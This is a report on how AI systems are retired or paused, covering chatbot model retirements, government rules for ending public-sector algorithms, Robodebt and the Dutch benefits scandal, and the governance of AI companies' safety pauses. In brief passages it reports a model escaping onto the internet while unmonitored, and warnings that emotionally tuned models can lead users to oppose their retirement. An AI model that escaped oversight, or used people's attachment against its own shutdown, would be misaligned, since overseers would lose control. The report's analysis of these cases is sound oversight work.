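The cases of GPT-4o and Opus 3 suggest five criteria. They apply to different decisions, because a company can close a model to the public but keep it available to researchers, or store its weights without running it.

| Criterion | What to measure | What it should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Users left | Number of people, hours of use and cost per person | Whether to end general access |
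| Quality of the substitute | Blind comparisons by the remaining users on their own tasks | When to end it |
| Dependence | How many people rely on the model for emotional support or essential work | How much notice and help to give |
| Research value | Requests from researchers and results that others may need to check | Whether to keep limited access |
| Danger of the weights | Dangerous abilities, security of storage and whether equal models are freely available | Whether to store, isolate or destroy them |

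A company should count users in people as well as percentages, because 0.1% of a very large service's users can equal the population of a small city. It should then compare the cost of serving them with what they would pay. OpenAI already lets some API customers buy dedicated capacity after a model's closing date, and a similar offer to chatbot users would show how much the model was worth to them. Their willingness to pay might still not justify keeping the model if the chips would earn far more elsewhere.

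Most people who find a new model just as good as the old one switch to it, so those who stay are likely to be the users for whom the replacement works worst. OpenAI cited the general move to GPT-5.2 as a reason to close GPT-4o, but that move is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 suited the 0.1% who still used GPT-4o. A better test would let them use both models without knowing which was which.

Users' dependence on a model can be a reason to keep it or to close it. Keeman and Keeman relay one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that such a model's behaviour becomes harder to control once many people are attached to it, so a company that waits for attachment to fade may wait indefinitely. But *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a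 paper on mental health applications, describes distress as an expected response to the abrupt loss of AI support, and warns of more extreme risks in rare cases such as delusional attachment.

Users' dependence on a model is therefore a better guide to how a company should retire it than to whether it should. OpenAI's notice periods were the wrong way round. It gave software developers, who can test a replacement and change a line of code, three to six months, and gave people who treated GPT-4o as a friend 15 days.

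A model's value for research is easy to overlook because few researchers are large customers. Keeman and Keeman could compare GPT-4o with its successors only because GPT-4o was still available in the API. Wu classified tens of thousands of protest posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to rerun the study with the same model unless the company grants special access.

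## Ending AI systems in public services

People whose benefits depend on a government algorithm usually can't switch to another one, as chatbot users can, and many don't know it exists, so they rely on the agency to notice when the system is failing and stop it. Several governments have written rules for when an agency must stop a system, but the rules leave out some of the systems that have done the most harm.

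### The US rule: comply or stop

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum by Russell Vought, director of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave federal agencies 365 days to either show that their "high-impact" AI followed a set of minimum practices or stop using it.

AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Vought listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding who gets benefits, detecting fraud and identifying criminal suspects. For each one, the agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, collect feedback and let people appeal. The impact assessment must compare the system with the agency's existing process and estimate its costs.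 Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

If a system does not meet all seven practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it until it does. The conditions for stopping and restarting a system are clearer than those in most AI companies' safety frameworks, because an official can easily check whether an impact assessment exists. But a system can meet all seven practices and still do more harm than good. Vought also told agencies to plan how to discontinue high-impact AI that is not "performing at an appropriate level", and left them to decide what level is appropriate.

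In several cases, an agency can lawfully keep a system that does not follow the required practices for high-impact AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. An agency can also decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The practices do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems.

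The Biden administration had already ordered agencies to halt non-compliant systems by December 2024, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. Vought's memorandum replaced that order and moved the deadline to 3 April 2026, so agencies had 16 more months to meet broadly similar requirements.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Missing information does not prove that a safeguard is missing, but most of these systems still had something to fix before April.

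Agencies reported closing few AI systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and according to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, some closed systems, some gave systems new labels and some did not answer.

| Agency | What it did around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the records for 90 high-impact uses in operation, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
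| Labor | Paused or discontinued every use that fell short, without saying how many |
| State | Said it had decommissioned nothing, though its list showed one high-impact pilot as retired |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, but had not finished an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one remaining high-impact use in operation did not yet meet every requirement |
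| Energy | Relabelled two Copilot office tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update and did not respond |

The clearest evidence that the rule stopped any AI uses comes from Veterans Affairs. If the 90 high-impact uses don't include the four that were withdrawn, about 4% of the department's high-impact AI left service, and some of that could return after more development.

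Relabelling a system can be reasonable. A general office assistant, for example, rarely decides anything about a citizen. But relabelling is harder to defend when the agency doesn't explain it. Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department's border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier record of the tool's safeguards.

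Whether a system counts as high-impact depends largely on whether the AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, many on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, argues that this is hard to judge when a person makes the final decision with the AI's help. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover more systems and create more work, but it would give officials less room to argue that the rule doesn't apply to a system.

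Agencies seem to read the definition of "high-impact" differently. High-impact uses make up 59% of the list at Veterans Affairs, but just two of nearly 450 uses at the Department of Health and Human Services, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, as Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*.

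Homeland Security has since widened its own exceptions. A directive that took effect in September lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including prohibitions such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly renewals should still apply to waivers of the practices OMB itself requires. But Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that the officer can lift a prohibition without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

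### Who can switch a system off

Clear triggers are of little use if nobody has the authority to act on them. In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to assign responsibility for overriding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and to make sure the people responsible know they have this power. The institute also recommends procedures for phasing systems out safely, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

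In public agencies, the people who see an AI system's errors seldom control the system. A caseworker may notice that a benefits tool keeps rejecting eligible people, but a technology department holds the contract and a minister is responsible for the savings target.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) divides the power to stop a high-risk AI system among its supplier, the agency using it and the regulator. A supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes back or disables systems that customers already have. An agency must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and must tell the supplier and the regulator. The regulator can order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a system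 within a deadline of at most 15 working days, and can ban or restrict the system if the supplier does nothing.

A European agency must stop using an AI system when it has reason to suspect a danger, whereas a US agency must stop when it has not completed the required practices. The European rule is more directly tied to danger, but compliance is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on what officials had reason to believe.

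The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Its duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's parliament and member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The latest deadline, August 2030, is for high-risk systems that public authorities already use, unless their design changes significantly.

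### Closing a system step by step in Australia

Australia has one of the most detailed public procedures for ending an AI system. Statements 40 to 42 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) set out seven requirements that would apply, for example, to a tax office closing a tool that selects returns for audit.

Statement 40 covers planning. The office lists which components it will shut down, disable or reuse, and records why it is closing the tool. It then identifies who depends on the tool and what could replace it. It might find that a separate fraud team also uses the tool's scores, or that auditors need a manual method in the meantime. Next, it tells staff, partners and users when and why the tool will close, and what they can use instead.

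To shut down the tool under Statement 41, the office must first preserve the records that later auditors or investigators would need, then disable the computing resources that served only this tool. It wipes servers and storage, reconfigures any shared equipment, and ends cloud services so that no data remains. Wiping the servers before preserving the records could destroy evidence of what the tool had done.

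If the system includes AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency adds that staff should shut down each agent's processes, delete its memory, and remove or repurpose the tools and logs that only that agent used. The logs may be the best evidence of what the agent did, so a careful office would copy them into the preserved records first.

Under Statement 42, the office writes up the closure, the lessons learnt and the effects on its continuing work, and sends a final report to the people concerned.

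The procedure explains how to close a system much more precisely than when to close it. Earlier parts of the standard tell agencies to set tolerances for error, compare error rates with those of human staff, and monitor costs and declining performance. An agency could combine these into a firm criterion, such as closing the tool if, for two quarters in a row, it makes more mistakes than the auditors it replaced, but the standard leaves that choice to the agency. It also does not require the agency to re-examine past decisions, so people whom the tool wrongly selected for audit might never find out.

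Agencies must meet these requirements only if they want to comply with the standard. *IDM's Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reports that the government has "encouraged" agencies to apply the standard.

### Why agencies really end systems

*Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, catalogues 61 automated systems that government agencies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Most of these decisions had several causes. The most common was agencies' doubts about whether the system worked, which played a part in about half of the cases. Press investigations, legal action and criticism from campaigners each contributed to a sizeable minority.

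In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns, 16 of them outside the US, against harmful algorithms in companies and governments. They built a timeline of each case from news reports, court documents and social media, then looked for common patterns. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, mostly by choice rather than because a court or a new law forced them to. Many had first tried to repair the system. Few explained why they abandoned it, and those that did usually cited the harm.

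Owners usually ended these systems after outside criticism. Oregon spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and stopped it two weeks after an Associated Press investigation. A US senator had also asked the department about racial bias. In other cases, too, owners responded only after the criticism became widely known.

Courts were effective, but every case that ended through a court or regulator took much longer than the others, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before they secured a settlement. Few people who lose a benefit could pay for a case like that.

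Johnson and colleagues did not count how often cost, protest, press or courts decided the outcome. They picked cases with plenty of public documentation, so their sample favours controversial systems. An agency that quietly drops a tool because it is too expensive leaves little for a researcher to find, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that some of the closures they studied had financial reasons. The federal list for 2025 included about 320 retired uses of AI, eight times the number of cases in their study, and most of the retired uses probably ended without a campaign.

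These quiet closures may become harder to study, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to include a retired use in only one yearly list.

Consumer products ended sooner than tools that organisations used on people who were unaware of them. Pittsburgh, for instance, tried out a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before the public knew. Stand-alone chatbots were also easier to drop than systems on which other processes depended. These findings suggest that a public list of AI systems may lead to more closures than a deadline would, because critics can't challenge a system until they know it exists.

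### Robodebt: five years from warning to stop

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a system for recovering welfare overpayments. It compared the income people reported each fortnight with tax office records of their yearly income. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips, the system spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

That method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and claimed unemployment benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have earned money in the months when they reported none. The system would calculate a debt even though the person had reported everything correctly, and the person would have to disprove it, sometimes years later.

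| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law | Ministers approved the scheme without changing the law |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt | The department did not appeal and kept using averages |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful | Officials never asked for a final version |
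| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 |

The government took almost five years to act on the first legal warning and two years and eight months to act on Carney's ruling. A week after changing the policy, it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

Before the Australian government ended Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. According to the royal commission into the scheme, Robodebt cost the government nearly A$1 billion and saved about A$400 million. The commission also heard from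 the families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, found in her July 2023 report that Scott Morrison, who was the social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also criticised other ministers and senior officials, and referred several people for further investigation in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times in all. It could not punish those who had already left. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred, then reversed that decision in 2025.

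Robodebt had plenty of warnings and a working appeals process, but the department treated each appeal it lost as one person's case, so the rulings never counted as evidence against the method. It would have helped to require any agency that loses several appeals on the same ground to either appeal to a higher court or stop using the method.

None of the rules above would clearly have applied to Robodebt, because its calculation was a fixed formula. Vought excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, and the introduction to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard* puts automated decision-making out of scope, though agencies may choose to apply the standard to it. Legislators have reasons to define AI narrowly, since a broad definition could cover every spreadsheet. But the simplicity of Robodebt's calculation did not help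 the people who received debt notices, and a rule based on the effect of a decision, whatever the technology, would have covered them.

### What remains after shutdown

An AI system can continue to affect an institution after the institution withdraws it. Frimpong (2026) calls these effects "AI debris" in a paper of the same name, sorts them into six kinds, and proposes a question for each that an auditor could answer from evidence.

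| What remains | Question for an auditor | Evidence from closed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to particular people | Are they still bearing losses from past decisions? | By 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims of a Dutch benefits scandal had received redress |
| Distrust | Are people sceptical of the institution even if the system never affected them? | The Dutch scandal led the cabinet to resign in January 2021 |
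| Unclear responsibility | Can the institution name who must put things right today? | In Australia, a new Robodebt investigation began more than five years after the stop |
| Lost skills | Could staff do the work competently without the system? | After court rulings against benefits algorithms, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry |
| Contaminated data | Do records still contain the system's labels? | Frimpong gives no documented case |
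| Old routines | Does the workflow still assume that the system's output exists? | Frimpong suspects this at Amazon but has no direct evidence |

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners did not revisit past decisions after abandoning an algorithm. For example, they found no sign that employers had reviewed job applications that an abandoned algorithm had rejected. British exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they withdrew all the grades an algorithm had adjusted and used teachers' assessments instead. Compensation is rarer and often reaches few people. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others in the same position received nothing.

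The Dutch case is the better documented of Frimpong's two examples. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. A parliamentary committee found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many fell into debt, and youth services removed more than 1,600 children from their homes. The algorithm was not the only cause. Officials also demanded full repayment of benefits over small errors, and even completely fixing the software would not have ended that practice.

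A closed system could plausibly leave contaminated data behind, though there is less evidence for this. If a system wrongly flagged 2% of 500,000 claimants, 10,000 false flags would remain in the records after it closed. Caseworkers might still act on them, and a replacement model trained on those records would learn to repeat the mistakes. An agency could prevent this by marking every label from the old system and excluding those labels until someone had checked them.

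The evidence on Amazon is weaker. Between 2014 and 2017 the company developed a tool to score job applicants, and the tool learned to mark down women's CVs. Nobody outside the company knows whether the tool changed how its recruiters judged people afterwards, and Frimpong acknowledges that any claim about this is an inference.

Frimpong's six kinds of effect do not include effects in other institutions, such as when the supplier of a cancelled system sells it elsewhere. The predictive policing company PredPol renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software, and other police forces remained customers.

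Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for dealing with what remains after a system is withdrawn. The agency first defines what should trigger a withdrawal, preserves the system's outputs and logs, and records how staff actually used it. It then reviews incidents and checks for bad data, old routines, lost skills, distrust and exclusion. It lets people challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, makes repairs, explains them publicly and records the lessons for future purchases. The Australian standard also includes preserving records and writing a final report, but it has no equivalent duty to correct past decisions.

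Frimpong reports no test of the proposed protocol, and no agency is known to have followed all 13 steps, so whether they reduce harm and what they cost are unknown. Frimpong also notes that organisations following it would have to document their own failures, producing evidence that others could use against them. Frimpong therefore expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers require it and protect those who report honestly.

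Auditors could run a small test now by sampling the 320 or so retired uses on the US government's list and asking two of Frimpong's questions about each: whether its labels are still in the agency's records, and whether anyone has reviewed its past decisions. They would have to start soon, because agencies may drop those entries from the next list.

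## Who decides, and who answers for the decision

A royal commission established who had kept Robodebt running. No comparable body examines decisions inside AI companies, so the main guide to who can stop a model is the companies' own published rules. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, those rules leave most of the power with the chief executive.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 still sets out who decides. The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU rules, relies on it for the details.

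OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI notes that its leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by withholding advice. Leadership picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group, and appoints members for one-year terms, so a member who kept recommending expensive stops could be replaced within a year.

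OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order different ones, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could also delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a company with a social mission) controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a new model. The nonprofit also had to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair, according to Delaware News' *AG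 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, considers this the most important of 20 concessions. But the rule binds directors, and the chief executive can delegate the first decision to someone who isn't a director.

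Some critics doubt that the nonprofit would ever use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The best counterexample is from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, but it reinstated him within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. An unused veto can still work, because managers avoid proposing what the board would reject, but outsiders cannot distinguish that from a veto the board is afraid to use.

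The committee's explicit power also covers releases, while most of OpenAI's 2026 pauses affected training. The board's general power to reverse decisions presumably extends to training, but OpenAI was vague about this in November 2026, writing that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

### Anthropic's two officers, its board and its Trust

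Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Anthropic's Risk Reports and also decide on the training or release plans that follow from them. The officer interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, checks major contracts and receives reports of violations. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between Amodei and the officer.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' risks. Otherwise, they normally learn of it afterwards. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. An outside review does not stop a model, but the Trust has indirect influence over every decision because it elects most of the board, which can replace the chief executive.

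Fortune reported in October 2026 that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the Trust elects. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

Public shareholders therefore cannot vote to impose or end a pause. Amodei is one of the seven founders, so the structure protects him from investor pressure whether he is cautious or reckless. If he is reckless, only the board and the Trust could step in.

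| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, who draft the Risk Report |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | The board and the Trust, if the case depends on rivals' risks; otherwise the board, through its general powers |
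| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit | The Trust, for a majority |
| What staff can see | A summary of test results and the group's recommendation, on request | The full Risk Report, for at least 200 people; a lightly redacted one for most others |

Staff are a further check. Anthropic lets them report violations anonymously, and at least one board member must be able to receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Employees cannot stop a model this way, but they can tell the board or the public if the official account is wrong.

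### Who gains and who loses from a stop

Most of the people who decide whether to stop an AI system would lose money by stopping it. Executives and staff usually own shares, and their company can lose revenue and its lead. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Rivals gain customers from a stop. The main beneficiaries are the people the model would have harmed, who do not know this and have no vote in the decision.

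Both companies try to keep financial motives from influencing the people at the top. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety matters, and Anthropic's trustees may not directly hold company stock. Neither rule covers the staff who run the tests and write the reports, so a director with no financial interest may still rely on evidence from people who have one.

The penalties for a wrong decision are mostly reputational so far. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. His explanation is more candid than most corporate statements, but it does not identify who approved running the model unmonitored or whether anyone had argued against it.

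### The pause that nobody outside can see

Outsiders can't judge a stop unless they know it happened. Tech Trenches raises this problem about Anthropic's delayed pretraining run. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run start, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin the run. A company could announce a delay to a run that was never going to be ready on time, and the public couldn't distinguish it from a delay made for safety.

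One reply is that Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by lying about the delay. It stated in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights. Under American securities law, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something to protect its weights.

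The disclosure is evidence that there was a delay, but it gives no original date, and "more than a month" is vague enough that it would be hard to prove false. Anthropic gave the dates only in November, in Amodei's essay. Investors can also sue over false statements in an essay, but they would normally have to prove intent or recklessness. Tech Trenches observes that the delay appeared first as a risk to investors and then, after the company had listed, as evidence of leadership on safety.

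The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to build the next one is even harder to check, because a single job run too early would look like ordinary research. Anthropic has not announced that anyone will log which jobs use the new model or publish such a log.

Some checks would take little effort. Before a run, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its training schedule, a short code computed from the document that changes if even one date is altered. It could release the schedule later, and anyone could recompute the code to confirm that it matched. This would prove what the schedule contained on the day the fingerprint was published, but not that the company intended to follow it. Cloud suppliers could confirm how many chips were busy, but probably not what they were doing, and a developer that delays pretraining usually gives its chips other work.

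### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could see both the schedule and the work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The announcement came 11 days before the prospectus and some weeks before the original start date, so METR's team may be the only outsiders able to confirm the delay.

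According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

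METR alone has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A favourable review from the lowest level is weaker evidence than one from METR, because the public might not see an unfavourable one.

An embedded evaluator has much better access than METR had before, because it can look for documents that the company did not think to offer. For its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had chosen or written all of this material.

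Six evaluators may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that their processes have been examined for decades. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of the security firm Black Hills Information Security hopes the arrangement becomes standard across the industry.

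Redaction also limits outside review. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came from a separate investigation between August and October, also with deep access. METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too.

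McCandlish's argument is reasonable for research methods, because competitors could use that information. It is much weaker for facts about a pause. A rival would learn very little about building models from knowing whether a run started in November or January, who approved it and what the safety review found.

OpenAI's plan is less ambitious. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that outside organisations will assess OpenAI's safety cases, safeguards and dangerous capabilities, and investigate serious cases of misalignment, in reviews that could take weeks or months. OpenAI wants each request clearly defined in advance and access proportionate to it. That suits a review of one model, but evaluators who have to define each request in advance may never ask about a decision they haven't been told about.

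Neither company has given its evaluators a vote. METR can publish its opinion that Anthropic should stop, but it has no formal part in the decision, unlike the committees that monitor drug trials.

### What state laws compel

State law now requires some of the disclosure that evaluators provide voluntarily. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

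| Law | Takes effect | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

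None of the three is built around a power to order a stop. New York came closest with a bill, passed by its legislature in 2025, that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

SB 53 can enforce a stop indirectly. It requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework promised to halt training at a certain threshold, continuing past it would break the law. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a developer that lied about having paused for safety could be fined.

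Under these provisions, a company can be fined only for breaking a promise it has made, so a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to keep its legally required framework general. Anthropic handles legal requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has its separate Frontier Governance Framework. Before enforcing OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level, California would probably have to show that the promise was part of the legally required framework.

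The fines are also small. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. For a company facing a pause that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the fine matters less than the publicity and the prospect of further violations.

The Illinois audits could matter more because they may help show whether a developer followed its procedures, including any for stopping. But an annual audit can come many months after a decision, and its usefulness depends largely on how much of the auditor's work the public sees. A pause alone is probably not a reportable incident in any of the three states, so these laws would not necessarily have required Anthropic to disclose its summer pause.

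Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses.

In the US, a comparable federal power has only been proposed. Under Anthropic's draft bill, according to Tech Trenches, the Commerce Department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries before a judge could halt a model. Nothing suggests that the Hugging Face attack came near either figure. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a broader power that would let a government agency set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate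 safeguards.

### A lawsuit and a request from the NSA

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's existing laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

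California's unfair competition law allows judges to order a company to stop a practice, but private plaintiffs must first show that they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it has spent its own resources countering the practice, which may help the nonprofits. They would then have to persuade a judge that developing a risky technology is an unfair practice, even though state law regulates it mainly through disclosure. The judge would also need to define an advanced model and decide what the companies must show before resuming.

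Even an unsuccessful suit could force the companies to hand over internal documents about their decisions, if it reaches discovery. It could also reduce what the public knows about the risk, because chief executives who see frank warnings quoted in a complaint have a reason to give fewer of them.

The government can also apply pressure without a court. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

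The two companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

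Unlike the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5, this was reportedly a request, so the companies could refuse it, accept it or comply in part without telling anyone. Naming the weak algorithms would help attackers, which is a good reason for secrecy. But the public also does not know the agency's criterion, the companies' answer or what would end the restriction, and disclosing these would not reveal how to break a code.

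### What a public record of a stop would contain

To judge a stop, outsiders need to know what criterion was used, what the evidence was, who decided, who disagreed, what losses the stop caused and what would end it. Much of this information is missing even for two of the best-documented stops of 2026.

| Entry | OpenAI's September pause | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A model reached the internet, which the safety case had ruled out | "A higher standard of safety" |
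| Evidence | A technical report with the times of the alerts and the stop | A count of security issues that staff fixed |
| Decider | The company | The company; Amodei announced it |
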